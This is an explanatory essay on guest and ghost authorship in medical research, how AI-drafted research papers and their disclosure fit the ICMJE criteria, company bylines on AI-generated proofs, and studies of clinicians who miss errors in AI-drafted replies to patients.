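Stern and Lemmens proposed in 2011 that readers sue guest authors, since journals and universities were reluctant to punish anyone. They define fraud as knowingly making a false statement that causes harm, in order to gain something of value. A guest who signs a journal's authorship form makes a false statement and gains a publication, and this harms subscribers, who pay for an article that the journal would otherwise have refused. This is fraud even if the article is accurate, so nobody has to prove that the science was wrong.

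They suggested a class action under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a US law against organised crime that also covers repeated fraud by mail or email. The act allows triple damages. If a subscription costs $100 and buys 100 articles, each subscriber loses $1 on a fraudulent article and could claim $3. For a journal with 50,000 subscribers, the total would be $150,000.

They proposed a different charge for companies, "fraud on the court", based on a 1944 case. In 1926 the glassmaker Hartford-Empire was struggling to get a patent. Its employees wrote an article praising their own method and persuaded William Clarke, the president of a glassworkers' union, to sign it. Hartford obtained the patent, sued its competitor Hazel-Atlas and won on appeal, in a ruling that quoted the article. When the article's true origin came out years later, the US Supreme Court threw out the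 earlier judgment. Hartford protested that the article was accurate, but the court answered, "Truth needs no disguise." If judges took the same view of medical articles, a drug company could not safely use a paper it had ghostwritten to defend itself.

The editors of *PLoS Medicine*, in *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), said the proposals deserved serious consideration. Bosch and colleagues also supported them but doubted that any law firm would take on such a difficult case for so little money. They preferred to add guest authors to the lawsuits that injured patients already bring against drug companies. They argued that a doctor who signs an article about a drug's safety should know that patients may come to harm if it is wrong, and so has a duty to take care. Saying that the company had supplied the summaries would be no defence. They hoped the threat of being sued would make academics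 check the data before signing.

They also pointed to the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the US government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually 15–25%. In 2004 Pfizer paid $430 million to settle claims over the drug gabapentin. The allegations included paying doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles. The whistleblower received $24.6 million, and the doctors who signed the articles paid none of the settlement.

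The vagueness Matheson complained about is a problem for any fraud claim. A guest author who honestly believed that a few comments were a substantial contribution did not knowingly lie, and several of the Prempro signatories still say the papers were their own work. A negligence claim avoids this problem because the court would ask whether the author took reasonable care, but the patient would have to show that the article influenced the prescription.

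As of January 2012, Bosch and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had sued a guest author. The later lawsuit over Study 329 was against the journal's owner and publisher, not the people who had signed the paper.

### Who enforces the rules

ICMJE makes authors responsible for ensuring that everyone on the byline qualifies. Under its guidance, editors should not decide who is an author or settle disputes. If the authors cannot agree, the institution where the research took place should investigate. This works for a junior researcher whose professor has left them off a paper, but in a ghostwriting case the company, the writer and the academic all agree, so nobody asks for an investigation.

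Stern and Lemmens give several reasons why institutions hesitate to punish guest authors even after a case becomes public. The academics are often successful and bring in grants, and it can be hard to establish what they did. Many heads of department also sign papers to which they contributed little, and punishing one guest author would invite questions about the rest. Medical licensing boards have been no stricter. Journals can earn a good deal by selling reprints of industry papers. Stern and Lemmens found no public sanctions by universities, and Lacasse and Leo knew of none. Barbara Sherwin's reprimand over a paper that DesignWrite had worked on is a rare exception.

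Journals seldom act against ghostwritten papers either. Bernisson traced 229 articles from publication lists belonging to five companies, including the opioid makers Purdue and Mallinckrodt and the tobacco company Philip Morris. Journals had retracted none of them and issued no expressions of concern. Being on such a list does not prove that an article is ghostwritten or wrong, but editors could reasonably start their inquiries with these lists.

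For years ICMJE kept a public list of journals that said they followed its recommendations. Journals joined by asking, and ICMJE did not certify them. In 2016 Matheson wrote that nearly 2,000 journals had adopted the recommendations, while ICMJE itself has only 17 member journals today. In May 2025 ICMJE announced that it had stopped keeping the list. ICMJE (2025) explained that many of the listed journals did not follow the recommendations, and that it could not verify which ones did. It also cited the growth of predatory journals, which charge authors fees but do little or no real review, and which could look respectable by being on the list.

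## AI-written research papers and the people who sign them

In January 2026, ICMJE added a separate section on AI to its recommendations. In the general principles, titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE repeats that AI tools cannot be authors and that humans are responsible for the accuracy of the output, which can sound authoritative and still be wrong. It also says that authors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and that every journal should have a similar policy.

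ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that authors should describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. They should be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in anything the AI produced, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. If they fail to disclose AI use, the journal may need to take corrective action, and the omission may count as misconduct "in some circumstances".

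ICMJE also tells authors to "carefully review and edit" whatever the AI generates. It doesn't define a careful review, ask authors to describe theirs or suggest how an editor could tell whether one took place. An author can truthfully write that they used ChatGPT to draft the introduction and discussion whether they spent 40 hours checking the draft against its sources or four minutes.

### Three researchers and the four criteria

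Suppose a medical journal receives three papers on whether shift work raises blood pressure, each from a different researcher. Dr Amara ran a study, wrote the manuscript in her second language and had a model polish the English. Dr Berg chose the question and directed an AI agent to find a public data set, plan and run the analysis, and draft the paper. He then reran the analyses, read the cited studies and sent the draft back twice with corrections. Dr Cole asked a model for a paper on shift work and blood pressure, skimmed the result and submitted it.

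| ICMJE criterion | Amara | Berg | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the work | Yes | Yes, through the question and the interpretation | Doubtful, since she supplied only a topic |
| Drafting or critical review | Yes | Yes, through review | No |
| Final approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, in form |
| Agreement to be accountable | Yes | Yes | She can agree, but could not answer a question herself |

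Amara is an author by any definition. Polishing can still change a finding, for instance by turning "was associated with" into "raised". She knows what she meant, so she can catch this by comparing the polished version with her original.

Berg qualifies too, though his rerun checks only the agent's arithmetic. If the agent dropped everyone who had left night work because of ill health, the rerun will drop them again and give the same reassuring numbers. Berg also has to examine the agent's choices. He can do so because he has the data, whereas Dr Hale had only the company's tables.

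Cole fails the second criterion and probably the first. Since the model cannot be an author either, her paper has no author under a strict reading of ICMJE. But authors judge for themselves whether they qualify, and her submission form would look the same as Berg's.

People like Cole exist. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. When referees criticised one submission, its authors replied that a language model had written all of it and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments. Another submission received good scores from experts who had read the polished first few pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

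### Is directing an AI like being a senior author?

Many scientists sign papers without writing any of the text, and this is widely accepted. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument on this practice, using two hypothetical professors. Professor Smith gives a postdoc called Charlie a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. Charlie writes a draft and revises it in response to Smith's criticisms. Smith then checks the argument and the citations and signs as senior author. Professor Jones does the same with a language model, also called Charlie, and discloses its use.

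Hurshman and colleagues argue that Smith is an author, and that Jones must therefore be one too, because they contributed the same things. Anyone who denies her authorship, they say, must also rewrite the authorship criteria, and many human senior authors would then probably lose their bylines too. They do not say that researchers ought to work as Jones does.

This is hard to fault under ICMJE's criteria, which concern what a person contributed, because Jones contributed a good deal. But her argument applies to Berg and not to Cole, because it depends on the thesis she supplied and on her checking.

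DesignWrite's comparison of its writers to postdocs was misleading because the writers worked on Wyeth's question. That objection mostly doesn't apply to Jones's model, which works on a question Jones chose.

Smith's postdoc, Charlie, is also an author. He has agreed to answer for the paper, and his career would suffer if he had made something up. Smith can therefore reasonably trust him on points she does not check, and two people vouch for the result. Jones's Charlie is an AI model and cannot answer for the paper, so Jones has to check the points that Smith could leave to her postdoc. If Jones checks only as much as Smith does, she may be just as much an author, but her readers have less reason to trust the paper.

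Members of the public seem to see a difference as well. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans about a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a PhD student or a language model. Participants thought delegating to the model was less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate work. They were not told whether the researcher checked the output, so they may have assumed that nobody did. Scientists and editors might answer differently.

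Smith and Jones are becoming hard to tell apart in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines writing a paper with a student by email, then learning that the student had mostly pasted his emails into ChatGPT and sent back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the byline but would find it strange to call the paper solely authored. A professor in this position has been relying on a co-author to exercise judgement when nobody was doing so.

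### What the signer should be able to explain

Authorship criteria settle who may sign a paper. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) addresses what signers owe to readers when they have used AI agents that can carry out research independently. It argues that these agents cannot be authors, since nobody can hold them morally responsible, and that their users have three duties: to oversee the agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents did, and answer questions from scientists and the public.

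Outsiders can ask an author a question and judge from the reply whether the author meets the duty to answer. This usually happens after publication, if at all, but a venue can ask first. The computer science conference STOC now does so by requiring video explanations.

Mirończuk sets a more exact standard, which is that authors need "authorial warrant" for each claim in their part of a paper, meaning they can understand, justify and defend it. A practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning without citing the model's output as a reason. They don't have to be able to produce the result from scratch.

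How much an author has to do depends on how they use the model's output. Suppose a model collects 60 possible references. The delegation is routine if the author assesses each one and searches elsewhere for anything missing. But if the author lets the model's list determine which studies count, the model has shaped the paper's substance, and the author needs a reason for the selection. The statement "we used a model to suggest citations" would be true in both cases.

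This standard distinguishes between the invented researchers better than ICMJE's wording does. Berg meets it if he can explain why the analysis excluded the people it did, but Cole cannot meet it. The psychiatrists who signed the report of Study 329 could not have met it for their claims about safety, because they had not seen the records. The standard would help less with the Prempro reviews, because a specialist such as Gloria Bachmann could perhaps have defended every sentence, and readers would still not have known who chose the question.

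One objection is that human science often fails the same standard. Mirończuk takes this point from the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that very large collaborations often have nobody who can answer for the whole paper, so the lack of such a person is a poor reason to exclude AI from authorship. Mirończuk responds by requiring warrant only for each contributor's own part. That works for a team, but Jones has no co-authors, so her part is the entire paper.

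Mathematics provides a harder case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and published the formal version as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading the code at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. An author of such a proof can justify the claim that the theorem is true by pointing to the checker, which is independent of the model that wrote the proof, but would find it much harder to reconstruct the reasoning line by line.

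The author still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, identifies this translation between code and human language as the weak point of formal proofs. Medical papers have no equivalent of Lean, since a program can check that a table adds up but not whether nine patients who withdrew from a trial had fainted.

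### How many authors disclose AI use

Journals adopted AI disclosure rules much faster than authors began to follow them. Mirończuk reports a study by He and Bu, who found that roughly 70% of the journals they analysed had an AI policy, but only about 0.1% of the articles they examined from 2023 onwards disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Statistical signs in the text pointed to much wider use.

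The share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions.

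| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, He and Bu | First quarter of 2025 | 0.43% |
| Mathematics preprints, Abrishami | April 2026 | 4% |
| Mathematics preprints, Abrishami | August 2026 | 25% |
| Preprints in two areas of mathematics, De Bie | 14–18 September 2026 | 40% |
| New mathematics papers, Quanta Magazine | Late November 2026 | About half |

These counts cover different papers, so they do not show a clear trend. The rise in Abrishami's figures is more reliable, but it could reflect more use of AI, more honesty about it, or both. The models improved greatly over those months, and the Leiden Declaration, published on 2 June, asked mathematicians to disclose their tools.

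A missing statement about AI use is also hard to interpret. In De Bie's sample, 53 papers reported using AI for the mathematics itself and 8 only for things like language or figures. Six stated that the authors had used no AI, and the other 85 had no statement. If every statement was true, between 40% and 96% of the papers involved AI. De Bie thinks the reported figures probably understate actual use, and recommends that authors who used no AI say so, which would at least make a missing statement more noticeable.

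De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors. Thirty-three had replied by the time of the article, and several promised to add a statement in their next revision. Forgetting, or not knowing that anyone cared, may explain a fair amount of nondisclosure. Brandon Yates, an independent researcher criticized for not declaring AI use in a physics paper, gives a similar explanation in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (Yates, 2026): the submission form had no field for it, and the publisher's rule was at least three web pages away from the journal's instructions.

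Other authors have reasons to keep quiet. If experts react like the participants in Niszczota and Conway's experiment, an author who discloses AI use loses trust that a silent one keeps. The silent author also risks little. Kretschmer reports that SODA required disclosure, but so vaguely that people who broke the rule rarely faced discipline. At least 12 of the 42 submissions in Kretschmer's own pile were poor papers that relied heavily on AI.

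Opinions differ on what authors should have to disclose. Mirończuk explains that the research ethicists Resnik and Hosseini would require disclosure only where AI use is intentional and substantial, and would leave it optional for editing. Under their rule, Amara would not have to disclose anything. ICMJE makes no exception for editing, and a rule that covers every sentence polished with AI may produce so many disclosures that readers ignore them.

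The bigger weakness of the statements is their content. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls a sentence such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" often true but weak, because it doesn't specify what the AI did or whether the author reviewed it. Xexéo proposes labelling individual sections or even paragraphs, with evaluation of the text as one of the core labels. Few authors are likely to label every paragraph, but they could easily add a line on who checked the AI's work and against what, which is missing from ICMJE's list.

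Disclosing that AI was used does not guarantee that anyone checked the text. *Ghost Authorship in Scholarly Publications* (So, 2025), a short review, ends with the acknowledgement "Generative AI has been used to prepare this manuscript." It reports that about 15% of researchers had taken part in ghost authorship in at least one project, and that about 11% of articles in medical journals had a ghost author. A few paragraphs later, a summary merges these figures into a claim that 11–15% of academic publications involve ghost authors, which confuses researchers with papers. A human writer could have made the same mistake, but anyone comparing the summary with the earlier text would have found it. The acknowledgement does not indicate whether anyone made that comparison.

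Springer plans to require AI statements in all new submissions by the end of 2026, according to De Bie, who is on the editorial board of one of its journals. That should raise the disclosure rate, whether or not authors read their drafts more carefully.

### Companies and models on the byline

Some papers of 2026 have no human signatory. In May OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with "OpenAI" as the only author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Fortnow's co-blogger that the result was the whole company's achievement, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Anthropic soon announced its own disproof, and a reader of Computational Complexity pointed out that its author was "Claude". According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI generally credits such papers to the company and Anthropic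 credits them to Claude.

In February, four theoretical physicists had tried a compromise. *What does generative AI mean for science?* (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett) describes their preprint, which listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This gives readers a human name, but if Weil did nothing except represent the model, he would be a guest author under ICMJE's criteria.

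The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, rejects all of these arrangements. It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans, and that the human authors alone are responsible for correct arguments and complete, accurate citations.

OpenAI replied that summer in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten more results. It argued that people who signed a proof that was wholly AI's work would give a false picture of what the system had done and of what "genuine human intellectual work" is. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

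OpenAI has a point about credit, because a mathematician who signed such a proof as its discoverer would be making a false claim, much as a guest author does. The mathematician Michael Harris answers, in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, that who counts as an author is a political choice rather than a matter of logic. He also points out that the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not permit collective authorship. OpenAI would have to name people to publish there.

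A reader of Harris's post proposed listing the AI as a co-author with no responsibilities, since the human authors already answer for everything in the paper. This would accurately show who did what, but readers assume that everyone named on a byline vouches for the work, and they would have to remember that one of the names does not. A contributor statement can give the same information without that confusion, for example by specifying that a model found the proof and that two named mathematicians checked it and will answer questions.

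Fortnow compares the company byline to the paper confirming the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line but lists nearly three thousand physicists at the end. Fortnow thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author. Fortnow also thinks that a model becomes a tool once its company releases it, and that outsiders who use it don't need to add the company to their papers.

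The ten results soon tested what a company's responsibility means. One of them improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own, which he considers plagiarism. The key step in another result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, although OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade.

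OpenAI changed the announcement and promised small updates to the paper. Its spokesperson repeated that the company took responsibility for correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The complaint is about citation, and nobody quoted in the article disputes that the proofs are correct. The Leiden Declaration makes citation part of an author's responsibility, but OpenAI did not mention it in its original promise.

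If a professor had signed the paper, Miller could have complained to the professor's university. When a company signs, the institution that would normally investigate is also the author. Other people have taken on some of the work of correcting the papers. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI in science, reports that a shared repository, announced on Terence Tao's blog in October, lets mathematicians fix incomplete citations and unclear proofs in OpenAI's later write-ups.

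None of this is a reason to reject the results. András Juhász of Oxford argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. A proof that Lean has checked is equally true no matter whose name is on it. Readers need a named person to be responsible for what Lean does not check, such as whether the paper credits Miller.

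### How far the comparison with ghostwriting holds

An undisclosed AI draft is a lot like a paper from DesignWrite. Readers don't know who wrote the text, and they trust it because of the signer's reputation. The signer received a finished, fluent draft, which makes it easy to correct a few details but hard to imagine a different paper.

Jones has some protection against this last problem because she decided on her thesis before the model wrote anything. Cole has no such protection because she let the model choose the argument and the evidence, as many of the Prempro signatories let DesignWrite do.

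The clearest difference from medical ghostwriting is that the company behind a researcher's chatbot, unlike Wyeth, usually has no stake in the paper's conclusion. Yates argues that AI declarations also work as advertisements, since each one names a commercial product in a scientific paper. But the company benefits whatever the paper concludes, so this interest should not distort the findings.

It matters more when an AI company publishes its own model's results, because the company has a product to promote. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work, but that its publicity operation "does not care about being 100 percent accurate". The company's name on the byline at least makes its commercial interest obvious, whereas Wyeth took care to hide its own. Outside researchers' ties to AI companies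 can be less visible. De Bie recommends that they always disclose money from these companies or early access to models.

A drug company could also replace the hired writer with a model. Its marketing staff could put the company's message in the prompt and send the draft to an academic, as DesignWrite did with its drafts. An academic who followed ICMJE's rules would disclose the tool and its purpose, but might not know what was in the prompt. The paper would still have a sponsor with a message to promote, but no medical writer to acknowledge.

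AI can also produce more papers than ghostwriters did, because it costs much less. DesignWrite took months over a paper and charged Wyeth a five-figure sum. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten of its results took about $2,000 of computing at its commercial rates, or around $200 each, excluding model development and staff time spent preparing the manuscripts. Ghostwriting was so expensive that only companies with something to sell did much of it, whereas any researcher can now afford a hidden AI writer. SODA received about 50% more submissions than it expected, and Kretschmer suspects that AI-written papers explain the increase.

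Because of these differences, the comparison fits the signer better than the writer. A model with no message to promote is a much less worrying ghostwriter than DesignWrite. But a person who signs without reading is a guest author in the old sense, and may be the only human involved. The Prempro papers at least had professional writers and company reviewers who knew the subject, even if they were biased, whereas nobody had read the SODA submission.

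Hidden AI authorship may also be harder to prove than human ghostwriting. In the Study 329 litigation, lawyers could question both Sally Laden and Martin Keller under oath about the first draft. When a researcher works alone and has a chatbot write the draft, the researcher who signs the paper is the only witness.

The model's logs could partly make up for this. A complete record of prompts, drafts and edits would show what the signer asked for, what the model produced and how much changed before submission, probably more reliably than Laden and Keller's recollections years later. It would not show how carefully the signer had read the passages they left unchanged. The record would also have to exist when someone asked for it, and in its rules on AI, ICMJE does not tell authors to keep one.

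## Doctors who approve AI-drafted messages to patients

Hospitals often keep the kind of record that ICMJE does not ask researchers for. When AI drafts a reply to a patient, the hospital's computer system can store the patient's message, the draft and the reply the clinician sent. Researchers have used these records to see how often clinicians use the drafts, and have run experiments to find out which errors clinicians miss.

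### From a patient's question to a signed reply

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure service that lets patients write to their doctors between visits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Many clinicians answer the messages after working hours.

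Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, has built a language model into the clinician's inbox to reduce this workload, according to *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026). When a patient asks, for example, whether a new tablet could be causing headaches, the model receives the question with some of the patient's record and drafts a reply. The clinician can send the draft unchanged, edit it, or write a new reply instead. In all three cases, the reply normally goes out under the clinician's name.

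These doctors are in a much better position than most of the academics who signed ghostwritten papers. They know the subject, can open the patient's record and are free to rewrite or discard the draft, but they lack time.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether such a reviewer catches dangerous mistakes. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, editing them as needed before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors that the researchers knew about. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

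- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

A careful reader could find the first two by checking what the draft stated. The other two were harder to find, because the draft could seem fine to anyone who did not go back to the patient's message and think about what might be wrong.

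PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five noticed the error in the reply about ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four faulty drafts.

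Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An edit, such as Dr Hale's change to an adjective, is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the substance.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% (15 physicians) thought they were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a message with an error in it. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine.

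The study was a small simulation. Five out of 20 is 25%, but with so few physicians the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. No patients could be harmed, so the physicians may have been less careful than at work, or more careful because researchers would examine their answers. The researchers also chose which errors to include, so the results do not show how often real drafts are dangerous. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study did not measure how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

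*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison, though with easier questions. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by the model GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the drafts edited by surgeons and 5 of the drafts the model revised.

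On routine questions, the drafts seem to have made the answers safer. One likely reason is that the surgeons' own answers were very short, averaging 90 characters against 335 for edited drafts. But the surgeons also accepted advice that differed from their own on small points. In the direct-editing condition, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One surgeon, who would tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in the model's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". The questions were general, with no individual patient whose symptoms a draft could overlook, so the result provides little evidence about cases like the child with ketoacidosis.

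### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

In live use, clinicians ignore most drafts. The first three rows below come from pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed.

| Setting | Share of drafts used |
|---|---|
| Pilot with 21,323 drafts | 12% |
| Pilot with 27 physicians | 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses |
| Pilot with 162 clinical staff | 20% |
| New York health system, 75 professionals, 2023–24 | 19.4% |
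| Stanford, sample of 1,570 messages, 2024–25 | 8% |

The New York figure comes from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of audit logs, which record what each user does in the system. Better instructions to the model raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had extra text to look past. Turnaround was nearly 7% faster with the drafts, although staff took slightly more steps. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message but warns that the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel out that saving.

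Two other pilots found no time savings. In one, described by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages. In another, staff took as long as before but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It reports that live pilots had low uptake and inconsistent time savings, and that clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

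The cataract study suggests why it is hard to save time. The surgeons averaged 52 seconds on an answer written from scratch and 28 seconds when they started from a draft. Nearly all the saving came from drafts they left unchanged, because they took about 50 seconds when they edited one. They spent roughly 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, enough to read a few sentences but hardly enough to check them against anything.

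Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used a much larger collection of messages, about 146,000 conversations from a rural US hospital system. Clinicians had written the replies in these conversations themselves, although Dartmouth's news article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The researchers used most of the conversations for training, then had models draft answers to about 700 test messages and used software to compare each draft with a clinician's reply. No patient received any of these drafts.

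The researchers estimated that the best models would reduce a clinician's editing by 25–26%, slightly more than the 24% reduction when they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Much of the editing in the live pilots may therefore reflect differences in judgement and style, so a heavily edited draft was not necessarily a bad one.

The models had one weakness that matters for safety. Without special instructions, they asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft explained that the medication might require some changes to her diet. Someone who checked every sentence of the draft might have found nothing false in it, but the physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

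### Why the drafts that clinicians use can still be wrong

Clinicians can decide quickly whether a draft is worth using, mostly from things they can see at a glance, such as a wrong name, an unanswered question or three paragraphs where one would do. Checking the medical advice takes longer, and by then the clinician has already judged the draft to be a good one. This screening leaves the faulty drafts that look right, so a clinician who ignores 80 or 90% of drafts is not necessarily a strict reviewer.

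Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, looked for this pattern in the Stanford sample. Clinicians had used 132 of the 1,570 drafts. An AI checker flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so the clinicians were choosing better drafts. Incomplete answers, wrong names and data from another patient's record were all less common in the drafts they used. Missed escalations, where the draft should have directed the patient to more urgent care, made up a slightly larger share in those drafts.

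That last difference was only about one percentage point. The checker flagged only 36 errors in the used drafts, so one or two more or fewer could have changed the result. Its assessments exactly matched a physician's on only half of the 100 messages the physician reviewed, and the clinicians may have corrected some errors before sending. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what happened with the ketoacidosis draft in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

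### Experience, training and automation bias

In the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, led by Thomas Dratsch, experience only partly protected reviewers from the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

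The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers made up the suggestions, getting the first ten right to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than in real systems. A smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had a more encouraging result for experts. False AI findings reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without the AI.

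Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, and doctors could do the same when a draft does not mention a blood clot.

Two randomised trials have tested language models directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of them, which recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received the model's original suggestions, and half received a set in which the researchers had put serious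 errors into three of the six. Physicians given the original suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians had been trained, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

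The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained to use AI. All could consult a newer model's suggestions, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. A traffic light would be little use for an error that all the models share, and a green one might make the reviewer less careful.

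Hiding doubtful AI output can also lead to errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 259 clinicians in which wrong predictions from an AI system made treatment decisions worse. Withholding those predictions helped overall, but it made the clinicians more likely to undertreat patients who needed care.

Wrong advice from people can mislead physicians too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

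### How many errors survive review

An invented example shows what a modest failure rate means at this scale. Suppose the clinicians in a hospital system use 10,000 AI drafts, 1% of the drafts contain a dangerous error, and reviewers catch 30% of those errors. There are 100 dangerous drafts, reviewers stop 30, and patients receive the other 70. In general:

errors sent = drafts used × error rate × (1 − share caught)

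Both rates are illustrative, but they are not wildly pessimistic, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a third of the faulty drafts. Hu and colleagues also cite a simulation with messages from invented cancer patients, in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. But that simulation used GPT-4, and most of the live pilots also used older models. Current models probably make fewer errors.

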